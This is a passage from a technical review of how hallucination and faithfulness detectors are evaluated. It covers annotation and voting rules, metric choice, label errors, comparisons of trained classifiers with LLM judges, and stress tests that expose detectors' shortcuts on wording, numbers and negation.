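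Crowd workers judged one sentence at a time but saw the whole summary. They first decided whether the article supported the sentence, and if it didn't, they chose a type of error. The instructions required no knowledge of linguistics and gave several examples of each type. Workers had to score above 85% on a qualifying test, and the researchers kept inserting artificial errors to check their work. In a pilot, workers had rated whole summaries on a scale, but they agreed with each other less often and the ratings did not show where the errors were.

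Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority verdict counted. They agreed on whether a sentence was faithful with a kappa of 0.58. They agreed less about the type of error, with a kappa of 0.39 even on sentences that all three had judged unfaithful. In a check of 20 summaries, the majority verdict came close to an expert's (0.86). Falke and colleagues had reached 0.65 with three crowd workers, so training annotators well seems to help.

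The voting rule matters as much as the instructions. Suppose three annotators each miss a real error 30% of the time and wrongly flag a faithful sentence 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

| A sentence is unfaithful if | Real errors missed | Faithful sentences rejected |
|---|---|---|
| at least one annotator objects | 3% | 27% |
| at least two object | 22% | 3% |
| all three object | 66% | 0.1% |

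Each of the three rules is used in published test sets. FRANK uses the second. Maynez and colleagues used the third, so the high hallucination rates they reported were probably underestimates. For SummEval, another set of news summaries, the usual conversion counts a summary as faithful only if every annotator gave it the top score for consistency, which amounts to the first rule.

### Why plain accuracy misleads

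A detector that never flags anything will have a high accuracy if most outputs in the test set are faithful. If 10 of 100 claims are unfaithful, a detector that passes all 100 is 90% accurate. A detector that catches 8 of the 10 unfaithful claims and passes 72 of the 90 faithful ones is 80% accurate.

| Detector | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 90% | 50% | 47% |
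| Catches 8 of 10, passes 72 of 90 | 80% | 80% | 66% |

Plain accuracy ranks the useless detector first. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on unfaithful and faithful claims, ranks the second detector first. Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, does too, but it gives the second detector a lower score than balanced accuracy does because that detector's 18 false alarms outnumber its 8 correct flags.

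If the test set had 50 claims of each kind and the detector's success rates stayed the same, its macro-F1 would rise to 80% and its balanced accuracy would not change. Balanced accuracy is therefore easier to compare across test sets. Macro-F1 gives a better idea of the false alarms that users would see, but only if the test set has a realistic share of errors. Seo and colleagues report macro-F1 on a sample that they had balanced to have equal numbers of both labels, so their scores don't reflect the false alarms that users would see.

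### The age of the summariser

By 2022 there were many small test sets, and papers that used different ones were hard to compare. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) combined nine of them into AggreFact. It also sorted the summaries by the type of model that wrote them. The oldest group came from models that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The second came from early transformers, and the newest from BART, PEGASUS and T5.

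About 70% of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries in the test data came from the oldest group of models. An overall score therefore mostly measured how well a detector found mistakes that newer models had stopped making, such as clumsy repetition. The table gives the balanced accuracy on these summaries.

| Detector | Oldest models | Early transformers | BART, PEGASUS and T5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QAFactEval | 80.3% | 69.1% | 61.6% |
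| SummaC-Conv | 78.9% | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| SummaC-ZS | 76.3% | 76.5% | 63.3% |
| ChatGPT, asked for a yes or no | 74.3% | 64.5% | 66.2% |
| DAE | 69.7% | 67.9% | 59.4% |
| QuestEval | 65.2% | 64.3% | 63.7% |

QAFactEval scored 15 points higher than QuestEval on the oldest summaries but two points lower on the newest. Much of the apparent progress from QuestEval to QAFactEval, both question-based detectors, thus came from catching errors that no longer mattered much.

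Age did not fully explain the results, since several detectors did slightly better on the newest XSum summaries than on the oldest. The detectors' ranking also depended on the choice of threshold. These figures use a separate threshold for each dataset and age group. When Tang and colleagues used only one threshold per detector for the newest CNN and Daily Mail summaries, SummaC-Conv fell from 70.3% to 61.0% and QuestEval rose from 63.7% to 70.2%. The margins of error were three to four points, so the top few detectors were hard to tell apart.

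They advised testing detectors on the output of current models. LLM-AggreFact, which *MiniCheck* introduced in 2024, was a partial step towards this. It combines 11 datasets, which include the news summaries in AggreFact as well as answers from search engines, replies to experts' questions and summaries of meetings.

The datasets had different labels, so combining them meant converting every label to "faithful" or "unfaithful". *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) lists the conversions. For example, LLM-AggreFact counts a claim as unfaithful if annotators labelled it "partially supported". Sentence C about the clinic, with its correct date and invented detail about charges, would be unfaithful under this rule. Even after conversion, the labels still reflect the different instructions that annotators followed.

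### FaithBench

FaithBench is deliberately difficult. Bao and colleagues ran five detectors on summaries that ten language models had written of the same passages. They kept passages for which the detectors disagreed about at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed confused or noisy passages, 75 passages and their 750 summaries remained.

Eleven annotators, about half of whom had published research on hallucination, marked suspicious spans and explained their reasons. A browser tool helped by highlighting the sentences in the passage that were closest in meaning to a selected span. Each span got one of three labels:

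- unwanted: a clear hallucination that a reader would not welcome
- benign: a clear hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports
- questionable: a case on which reasonable people may differ

Each summary takes the worst label given to any of its spans. From best to worst, the labels are benign, questionable and unwanted. A summary with no marked spans is labelled consistent.

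Two or three people labelled each summary independently and then discussed their differences. In the first round, agreement could be as low as 0 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. After discussion, alpha was 0.75 for summaries labelled consistent or unwanted. It was 0.68 with benign cases as a third class, and 0.58 with questionable cases as the third class and benign ones counted as consistent. Even specialists often miss errors until someone points them out, and they still disagree about borderline cases afterwards.

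Detectors did little better than guessing when Bao and colleagues counted both unwanted and questionable summaries as unfaithful. RAGAS, which splits a summary into claims and has GPT-4o check them, had the best balanced accuracy, at 62.3%. When GPT-4o judged whole summaries, it scored 56.2%. The best of three MiniCheck models scored 55.2%, and the larger AlignScore model scored 52.0%. For nine of the 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were unwanted hallucinations that the detector missed.

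These scores are weak evidence of how well detectors work in ordinary use, because the summaries were selected for disagreement among five detectors, and whenever the five disagree, some of them must be wrong. The selection is also unfair to those five, which include GPT-4o and TrueTeacher.

Two papers can also report different accuracies for the same judge on the same test set if they treat borderline cases differently. Tamber and colleagues used the same test set but left out benign and questionable summaries, and gave each summary the worst label that a majority of annotators supported. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-4o scored 62.5% instead of 56.2%.

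### Wrong and ambiguous labels

If 7% of the labels in a test set are wrong, even a perfect detector will score only about 93%, and a better detector can score lower than a worse one that makes the same mistakes as the annotators. To find out how common wrong labels are, Seo and colleagues sampled 1,749 claims from the 11 datasets in LLM-AggreFact and from HoVer, SciFact and CoverBench, after removing claims that were too vague to check or that copied the source.

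Checking each label by hand took about four minutes, so the researchers first used four language models to judge the claims. Where at least one model's verdict differed from the human label, three LLM judges assessed that model's reasoning for completeness, logic and soundness. This left 344 claims with a plausible model-generated argument against the human label. Two of the researchers then read each argument and decided whether it was right.

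They concluded that 117 claims (6.7% of the sample) had the wrong label and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases the models were wrong. One ambiguous claim, about the "Red Devils", was faithful only to a reader who knew that this is a nickname for Manchester United. Others rounded a figure in the source, such as 1000.3 to 1000. Sentence D could easily be judged ambiguous too, because it says "about 3,900 adults".

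Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed how the detectors ranked. The table gives macro-F1, with the rank among nine detectors in brackets. The general language models had no worked examples in their prompts.

| Detector | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
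| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

MiniCheck fell from second to fifth, but part of this fall may be due to how the researchers cleaned the data. They corrected or removed only claims on which a general language model had disagreed with the label. This was likely to help similar models more than a classifier trained for the task. The last column also suggests this, because o1's score of 9.4 is far below what guessing would give. The ranking excluded the four models that had picked out the claims, but o1 has the same developer as two of them. The researchers also judged a model's argument instead of labelling the claim afresh, and that argument could have swayed them.

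Most of the changes affected claims labelled "unfaithful", which fell from 869 to 693, while faithful claims rose from 872 to 897. Among claims from CNN and Daily Mail summaries, unfaithful ones fell from 47 to 21, apparently because annotators had been too strict or had counted debatable cases as errors. Seo and colleagues warn against applying their percentages to the full datasets, because they had filtered and balanced the sample and had not checked every label.

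### Whole summaries and their sentences

Labels can also be too lenient. Under the strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a summary unfaithful, but an annotator who is tired or going by general impression might accept a summary that is mostly right. Such an annotator might pass a summary made up of sentences A, B and D about the clinic, because two of the three are faithful. Its sentence scores average 0.67, but the strict rule gives it 0, the lowest of those scores.

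Zhang and colleagues call this tendency averaging bias and tested for it in August 2026. They used five open-weight language models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, to judge every sentence of the summaries in four test sets. They then calculated the minimum and average of each summary's sentence verdicts and measured how strongly each score correlated with the summaries' existing labels.

If the judge were perfect and the annotators followed the strict rule, the minimum would match the label exactly. A higher correlation for the average therefore suggests that the labels do not follow the rule. This inference holds only if the judge is accurate enough, because one wrong verdict can change the minimum from 1 to 0 but moves the average only slightly. The researchers calculated what percentage of sentences a judge could get wrong before the test became unreliable. The limit was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN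 and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other (the rest of LLM-AggreFact), and the other two sets had no limit below 50%.

They also looked for "suspicious" summaries, meaning those labelled "faithful" in which each of the five judges had flagged at least one sentence as unfaithful. One annotator checked the sentences that all five judges had flagged in up to 25 of these summaries per test set. The correlations in the table are for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate judge.

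| Test set | Minimum | Average | Judges for which the average did better | Suspicious share of "faithful" summaries | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 5 of 5 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 3 of 5 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 5 of 5 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

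The manual check is good evidence that some summaries labelled "faithful" contain real errors. The evidence that annotators were averaging is weaker, particularly in the two test sets where the effect looks strongest. Nobody judged the HaluEval summaries. Half are reference summaries from CNN and the Daily Mail, which the dataset assumes to be faithful, and ChatGPT wrote the other half to contain errors. An unsupported sentence in a reference summary, such as a stray advertisement for more football news, shows that the assumption was wrong but not how people judge summaries.

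In AggreFact-Other, the annotator discarded 54% of the sampled sentences as fragments or unclear, leaving only 28 for estimating the judges' error rates. In AggreFact-CNN, only 399 of the 1,017 summaries came from a dataset whose annotators scored whole summaries. For the rest, annotators marked individual words or sentences, so they are more likely to have overlooked an error than to have averaged it into an overall score.

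The judges may also not meet the accuracy condition. Their estimated error rates were all below the limits, but the estimates came from only 25 summaries per test set, and on AggreFact-CNN every judge's 95% confidence interval extends above the 17.5% limit. The small differences on AggreFact-CNN do not rule out averaging, because in a simulation with a perfect judge, the average led by only 0.03 even when 60% of the labels followed an averaging rule.

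Zhang and colleagues also split the human-labelled summary sentences in TofuEval and MSumBench into atomic claims. For all five judges on both datasets, the average of a sentence's claim verdicts matched the human label better than the lowest verdict did. Of 20 sentences in which all the judges had flagged a claim, nine contained a real error. One sentence cited Resolution 20-0386 when the source had 21-0386, and another called a vote unanimous when the source recorded only that "the ayes have it". People can easily miss small errors like these in an otherwise correct sentence, so asking them to label each sentence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

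These findings matter for rankings because scoring against lenient labels gives lenient detectors higher scores. A strict detector that finds an error the annotator missed is marked wrong. Someone building a new test set can reduce this bias by asking annotators to judge every claim and having a second person review the cases where several good detectors disagree with the label.

### Trained classifiers against LLM judges

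Tamber and colleagues compared the two kinds of detector on AggreFact's newest summaries, RAGTruth summaries, TofuEval's meeting summaries and FaithBench. For the results in the table, each detector judged whole summaries, and all the language models had the same prompt, with no worked examples. HHEM is a small classifier from the company Vectara, where most of the researchers worked.

| Detector | Kind | Parameters | Average balanced accuracy |
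|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | not public | 77.4% |
| o3-mini | LLM judge | not public | 76.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | LLM judge | 72 billion | 75.3% |
| MiniCheck | trained classifier | 7 billion | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | LLM judge | 70 billion | 73.2% |
| HHEM-2.1 | trained classifier | 110 million | 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | LLM judge | 7 billion | 65.7% |
| TrueTeacher | trained classifier | 11 billion | 62.5% |
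| AlignScore | trained classifier | 355 million | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 | LLM judge | 8 billion | 58.2% |

Training helps a small model a lot. MiniCheck beat an untrained language model of the same size by almost eight points, and HHEM matched the untrained model with about a sixtieth of its parameters. The largest judges were still the most accurate. All these models are now old, and both kinds of detector have improved since.

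The gap also depends on how hard the claims are. Seo and colleagues found that o1 with worked examples beat MiniCheck by 3.4 points on the claims from LLM-AggreFact and by almost 16 points on the harder CoverBench.

In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics: The Mirage of Hallucination Detection*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison. They tested six sets of metrics on four datasets of dialogue and question answering, with output from 37 language models. The metrics ranged from word overlap to an LLM judge. The paper calls the judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model.

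Only two of the datasets, BEGIN and HaluEval, had labels for individual responses. The table compares the judge with Critic, an entailment classifier trained on dialogue. The scores are weighted F1, the average of the two labels' F1 scores weighted by how common each label is. Guessing scores 0.50 to 0.56.

| Dataset | GPT-4o-mini | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN, film conversations | 0.84 | 0.77 |
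| BEGIN, topical chat | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| BEGIN, Wikipedia conversations | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| HaluEval, dialogue | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.66 | 0.53 |

Critic scored highest on two of the three parts of BEGIN, which resembles its training data, but did no better than guessing on HaluEval. The judge scored only slightly lower on those two parts, clearly scored highest on HaluEval, and did better than guessing on every dataset. SHAM-Bench later found a similar pattern in detecting unsupported spans, where GPT-5-mini did better than trained detectors on unfamiliar tasks.

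The "mirage" in the subtitle comes from unbalanced data. In two parts of BEGIN, most responses were hallucinated. Two of the metrics labelled every response in those parts a hallucination, so they appeared to agree with better detectors. Balanced accuracy would have revealed the problem, because both metrics would have scored 50%.

For the other two datasets, Kulkarni and colleagues generated responses with the 37 models but had no human labels for them, so they could only check whether the metrics gave consistent results. Often they did not. For example, Gemma models tended to decline to answer. These refusals scored low on a metric that compares the response with the source, but high on Critic and the LLM judge, because a refusal contains no false claim. Which model seemed to hallucinate least therefore depended on the metric.

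### FaithJudge: showing the judge labelled examples

Tamber and colleagues made an LLM judge much more accurate on a fixed set of sources. When the judge checks whether a new summary is faithful, their method, FaithJudge, adds other models' summaries of the same article to the prompt, along with the spans that people marked in them, the labels and the related passages in the source.

Suppose annotators have already marked "310 patients" in one summary of the clinic text and "free of charge" in another as errors. A judge given these marks has examples of where models tend to go wrong with this source. If a new summary states that the clinic "saw 310 people last year", the judge only has to recognise a known error in different words. The examples also show how strict the annotators were, for instance about the subtraction in sentence D.

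The researchers tested the method on FaithBench by giving the judge nine labelled summaries of each article and asking it to assess the tenth. They left out summaries labelled benign or questionable. The middle column shows how well each model judged whole summaries without examples, using the better of two prompts.

| Judge | Without examples | FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 68.8% | 84.0% |
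| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 79.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 77.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.4% | 71.9% |

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge caught 322 of 396 unwanted hallucinations and passed 176 of 203 consistent summaries. More examples mainly helped it catch more errors. When benign and questionable summaries counted as unfaithful, its balanced accuracy was 77.6% with examples and 65.2% without. The gains were smaller on RAGTruth, at 10 points for descriptions of data, five for summaries and four for answers to questions.

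FaithJudge's ranking of models was also closer to the human annotators' ranking than that of Vectara's older leaderboard, which uses HHEM. When the researchers ranked the ten models in FaithBench by their number of hallucinated summaries, FaithJudge ordered six of the 45 pairs of models differently from the annotators, while the older leaderboard differed on 16.

However, people must first label several outputs for every source. This is practical for a leaderboard, where each new model summarises the same articles and the labels can be reused. It does not work for a hospital that wants to check a summary of a new patient's record, because no labelled summaries of that record exist. The nearest substitute is general examples from other sources, which Seo and colleagues found also help. The 84.0% should therefore not be taken as an LLM judge's accuracy on new documents.

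### Choosing between them

A strong LLM judge tends to be more accurate when the task is new or the claims need several steps of reasoning, while a trained classifier tends to be more accurate when the outputs resemble its training data. FaithLens, a recent classifier, has roughly matched a leading general model on short claims. Neither type is reliably better on every dataset, so published averages are only a starting point for choosing between them.

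The classifier is cheaper. In the comparison of FaithLens with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 cost about 150 times as much. The difference hardly matters for a few hundred outputs a month, but it can decide which detector to use when a company checks every answer its chatbot gives, or when a developer uses the detector's verdicts as rewards in training.

A classifier that runs on an organisation's own computers also keeps the source private. Most of the strongest judges are available only through their developers' services, so a clinic that used one would have to send patients' records to another company. An open-weight language model avoids this, but a good one needs far more powerful hardware than a classifier with a few hundred million parameters.

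A fixed model also keeps scores comparable over time. The same classifier with the same settings will score the same outputs nearly the same way next year, so a rise in the hallucination rate reflects a change in the outputs. If the developer of a hosted model changes or withdraws it, new scores cannot be compared with old ones. Upgrading any detector causes the same problem. For example, Tamber and colleagues intend to replace o3-mini in FaithJudge as better judges appear, so scores from before and after each replacement will not be comparable.

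Their own tests show how large the difference can be. Three language models each used FaithJudge to judge 511 responses written by the three models. The table shows how many responses each judge flagged.

| Judge | Responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash | Responses by o3-mini | Responses by Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31 | 29 | 72 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 64 | 105 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71 | 94 | 110 |

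Depending on the judge, o3-mini's hallucination rate was 6%, 13% or 18%. The order of the three models changed much less.

The experiment tested whether LLM judges favour their own outputs, a common worry. No judge put itself first unless the others did too. Gemini ranked itself just behind o3-mini, although both other judges ranked Gemini first. This is reassuring, but three models are a small sample, and the human-labelled examples in the prompt may have kept the judges from favouring themselves. Using a judge from a different developer than the model under test is an easy precaution. A classifier may also have this bias if it learned from labels that a language model assigned.

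Users should test any detector on their own outputs before relying on it. With 100 faithful and 100 unfaithful examples, a balanced accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about plus or minus six points. A sample of this size is large enough to reveal a detector that fails on the task, as Critic did on HaluEval, but usually too small to show which of two detectors is more accurate when they are as close as MiniCheck and GPT-4o.

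## Finding a detector's shortcuts and blind spots

A detector can agree with people about most outputs without checking any facts. Suppose a test set has 50 sentences copied from their sources, 45 of them faithful, and 50 paraphrases, 10 of them faithful. A detector that passes every copied sentence and rejects every paraphrase is right 85% of the time. But it would pass sentence B about the clinic, which is false but uses the source's words, and reject sentence A, a correct paraphrase. If a better summariser produces 45 faithful paraphrases out of 50, the detector's accuracy across all 100 sentences drops to 50%.

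Copying is a shortcut in this example. *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto, 2022) calls such a feature a spurious correlate, meaning that it correlates with human judgements in the usual test data but not in data built to separate the two.

### Word overlap as a shortcut

Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto tested how well the classifiers FactCC and DAE predicted human ratings of summaries by 16 models, and compared them with density, the average length of the passages that a summary copies from its article. Density predicted the ratings about as well as DAE and better than FactCC. Both classifiers' scores correlated more strongly with density than with the ratings. DAE had a correlation of 0.76 with density and 0.38 with the ratings, and FactCC had 0.59 and 0.36.

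These correlations don't prove that the classifiers relied on copying, because human ratings, unlike density, contain random error. Ranking the summarisers gave better evidence. The table shows how often each method picked the more faithful of two summarisers, first among all 16 and then among those that were highly faithful but copied little.

| Method | All models | Faithful models that copy little |
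|---|---|---|
| Density | 81.0% | 40.5% |
| DAE | 80.4% | 37.9% |
| FactCC | 78.9% | 38.3% |
| Classifier trained to ignore density | 85.3% | 59.2% |

Models in the second group differ less in faithfulness, so they would be harder to rank with any method. But the last row shows that a classifier could do better. Durmus and colleagues gave the classifier a second task, predicting density, and reversed the training signal from that task, so the classifier learned internal representations from which density was hard to predict.

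They found similar problems in dialogue. On one dataset, a combination of a reply's length and perplexity (how unlikely the words are under a language model) predicted people's ratings of general quality better than any trained metric, although neither measure takes the conversation into account. For replies that had to be based on a Wikipedia passage, word overlap predicted human labels better than two trained metrics.

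FactCC and DAE are now outdated, but newer detectors have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) trained a small neural network to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as shared word pairs, shared names and the proportion of new words. They called a summary easy if the network was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six detectors they tested, including AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini, did best on the easy summaries and clearly worse on the hard ones. Some of the drop may come from labelling errors, because mislabelled summaries are more likely to end up in the hard group.

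Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, sorted the claims in LLM-AggreFact by the share of their word pairs that also occurred in the source. In summaries and long answers, three MiniCheck models, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo caught only about half of the unsupported claims with the highest overlap. They also wrongly rejected more supported claims when overlap was low. Their accuracy therefore depends on how much a claim copies from the source. This doesn't mean that the detectors count words, since a small error in a copied sentence is easy for anyone to miss.

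Detectors with similar average accuracy can also differ widely in which claims they flag. The largest MiniCheck model and GPT-4-turbo had average balanced accuracies of 77.4% and 76.2%, but on five of 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of them were flagged by both.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to edit an output and score it again. The score should fall if the edit makes one fact wrong and stay about the same if it changes only the wording. *GO FIGURE* (2020) includes a related requirement that a metric's score track the level of factual error in a summary.

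For the clinic text, the tests might look like this:

| Tested | Faithful sentence | Score should fall | Score should stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation | "The clinic treated 310 children last year." | "The clinic treated 310 patients last year." | "The clinic's patients last year included 310 children." |
| Number | "The clinic treated 4,200 patients last year." | "The clinic treated 4,800 patients last year." | "The clinic treated four thousand two hundred patients last year." |
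| Negation | "The clinic opened in 2019." | "The clinic did not open in 2019." | "The clinic did not open until 2019." |
| Outside detail | "The Leeds clinic opened in 2019." | "The clinic in Leeds, a city in Yorkshire, opened in 2019." | "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019." |

The detail about Yorkshire is true, but the source does not contain it. Testing whether a detector combines passages requires editing the source instead. Deleting "The clinic in Leeds opened in 2019" should lower the score of sentence A, which needs that sentence for support, but adding an unrelated sentence about parking should not lower it.

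Two numbers summarise the results for N pairs, where s is the detector's score:

consistency = (1/N) Σ I[s(damaged) < s(original)]

instability = (1/N) Σ |s(reworded) − s(original)|

I is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so guessing gives a consistency of about 50%. Both numbers matter, because if rewording moves scores by 0.2 and a real error moves them by 0.1, a low score is weak evidence of unfaithfulness even when consistency is 100%.

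### Corrections, rewording and filler

Ramprasad and Wallace ran this test on summaries that people had found unfaithful and then corrected with small edits. They also had a GPT-4 model reword the summaries without changing their meaning. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, reliably scored the corrected versions higher, and its scores changed little after rewording. Corrections did not meaningfully improve QuestEval's scores. Harmless edits strongly affected the scores of several other detectors, including SummaC-Conv and AlignScore. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source often raised a score as much as correcting the error did.

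They then tested filler, choosing the phrase "the document discusses" after searching high-scoring summaries for common word pairs. On its own, this phrase scored over 0.2 points higher than the real summaries with SummaC-Conv, AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval, a T5 model that answers yes/no questions about a text. Adding filler to a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting its errors. In one example, chosen for its large effect, MiniCheck's score for a claim that water has "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49. Filler barely affected GPT-4o-mini's scores.

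These results are from 2024. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) repeated the rewording tests with a newer MiniCheck model of 7 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries of science-fiction stories, computer science papers and judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The table gives average scores for the court judgments. BARTScore measures how likely a summarisation model would be to produce the summary from the source.

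| Detector | Original | Paraphrased | Irrelevant source sentence added | "Equivalent" negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Paraphrasing hardly changed MiniCheck's average but lowered AlignScore's by more than a quarter. However, an average can stay steady while individual scores rise and fall. SummaC-ZS's average looks stable under paraphrasing, but across all the edits, its scores for individual legal summaries moved more than those of any other detector except AlignScore. On the stories and papers, paraphrasing changed every detector's average by 0.04 or less.

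Developers can also train a detector to ignore rewording. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Paraphrase Consistency for LLM Hallucination Detection*, translate each training example into French and back, then solve

minimise CE(y, p) subject to J(p, p′) ≤ ε₁ and CE(y, p′) ≤ ε₂

Here y is the correct label, p is the prediction for the original example and p′ is the prediction for the reworded one. CE is the usual classification loss, and J measures how much the two predictions differ. During training, the penalty for breaking a constraint grows until the model meets it more closely. On LLM-AggreFact, this method gave an average F1 of 79.7 with DeBERTa, compared with 77.1 for FactCG, and 79.1 with Flan-T5, compared with 78.5 for FactCG. Lin and colleagues did not measure whether verdicts changed less after rewording, so the gain could have come partly from more varied training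 text.

### Known errors of known size

Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *BUMP*, used errors written by people to test how metrics handle different types of error. Crowd workers created 889 pairs of summaries, each by adding exactly one error to a reference summary of a CNN or Daily Mail article. For 693 of the pairs, the workers had to introduce a specified type of error. The table shows results for those pairs.

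| Metric | Consistency | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 60.1% |
| DAE | 87.9% | 63.7% |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 71.5% |
| SummaC | 68.4% | 55.9% |
| ROUGE-2 precision against the source | 67.2% | 53.2% |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 57.2% |

The two columns differ because they involve different comparisons. Suppose an error lowers one summary's score from 0.9 to 0.8, while a faithful summary of a harder article scores 0.6. Consistency only requires the detector to score the original above the version with the error, which it does here. But no threshold accepts the faithful summary at 0.6 and rejects the flawed one at 0.8. BARTScore was good at choosing between two versions of a summary but poor at judging a single summary. Its consistency may also be inflated, since its underlying model was trained on CNN and Daily Mail summaries and may have scored the unedited ones higher simply because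 they resembled its training data.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scores keep falling as errors accumulate. The researchers had a language model write five versions of the reference answers to 100 questions, from a correct paraphrase to one that kept about 20% of the facts. In one series, the date of the Declaration of Independence moves from July 4, 1776 to August 5, and then to 1781. They measured the agreement between scores and error levels with Kendall's tau, which is −1 if scores always fall as errors increase.

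The claim-splitting method RAGAS scored −0.95 with GPT-4o-mini. Six open-weight LLM judges that rated whole answers scored between −0.70 and −0.86. Llama 3.3 70B allows a closer comparison because the researchers used it both ways. It scored −0.86 as a judge and −0.94 when it split the answers into claims for an entailment model to check.

Splitting an answer into claims therefore seems better for grading how bad the answer is. But this test favors that method, because the share of correct claims falls with each added error, whereas a judge following the strict rule should reject an answer with one error as firmly as an answer with ten. The judges are also old, since Gharsallah and colleagues reused experiments from 2025, and the answers were checked against a reference answer instead of a source document.

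### Wrong relations between correct names

Sentence B gives the number of children as the number of patients. One of Ma and colleagues' pairs contains almost the same error. The article values a drug seizure at $105 million and mentions 250 kilograms of cocaine, but the edited summary values the drugs at $250 million.

Nearly every metric was worse at detecting errors built from the article's own material than errors that introduced new material. For wrong verbs or actions taken from the article, FactCC had a consistency of 49% and ROUGE-2 52%, about the same as guessing, and SummaC had only 61%. DAE, which checks grammatical links between words, reached 87%.

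No equally direct test of recent models exists, but the available evidence suggests improvement. When GPT-5.4 sorted the errors GPT-5-mini missed in Huang and Lane's benchmark, it classed only 7% as misattributions, compared with 14% as overgeneralisations and 11% as unsupported details. Nobody counted how many misattributions GPT-5-mini caught, so its miss rate for them is unknown.

### Numbers and arithmetic

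In an example from *NumPert* (2025), a model accepts a true claim and still accepts it after a changed number makes it false. Aarnes and Setty (2026) measured this in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* by taking true claims paired with evidence and changing the number in each claim so that the evidence no longer supported it. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for GPT-5.4 Pro and three versions of Qwen3-8B.

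| Claim | GPT-5.4 Pro | Qwen3, untrained | Qwen3, trained on unchanged claims | Qwen3, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged (should pass) | 78 | 86 | 96 | 93 |
| Wrong number after "about" | 93 | 85 | 9 | 96 |
| Wrong number in the other format (words or digits) | 86 | 70 | 7 | 96 |
| Wrong range | 93 | 82 | 9 | 96 |
| Random number | 90 | 87 | 13 | 100 |
| Negative number | 39 | 27 | 8 | 98 |
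| Number replaced by # signs | 17 | 9 | 6 | 100 |

Training on ordinary claims made Qwen3 better at accepting true claims but almost unable to detect wrong numbers. It had evidently learned to classify claims by something other than whether their numbers were correct. A test set without altered numbers would have shown only the improvement.

GPT-5.4 Pro has a much smaller blind spot for ordinary wrong numbers. Its overall accuracy on changed claims is low, at 74%, mainly because of the last two rows. It is debatable whether replacing a figure with # signs makes a claim false or merely incomplete, and only 52 claims had negative numbers. Training a small model on altered numbers raises its accuracy to the same level or higher, but mostly for the kinds of change it has seen. Without # examples in its training, Qwen3 caught only 13% of the claims with # signs.

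None of these changes requires a calculation, so the results provide little evidence about sentence D, with its 3,900 adults. The closest evidence comes from tests by Seo and colleagues, in which o1 did much better than MiniCheck on CoverBench, the set that includes tables and structured data.

### Negation

A detector has to distinguish "did not open in 2019" from "did not open until 2019", although both contain "not". Ramprasad and Wallace found that MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewording added a negation without changing the meaning. One such rewording changed "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day" to "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they thought". GPT-4o-mini was also affected, but less.

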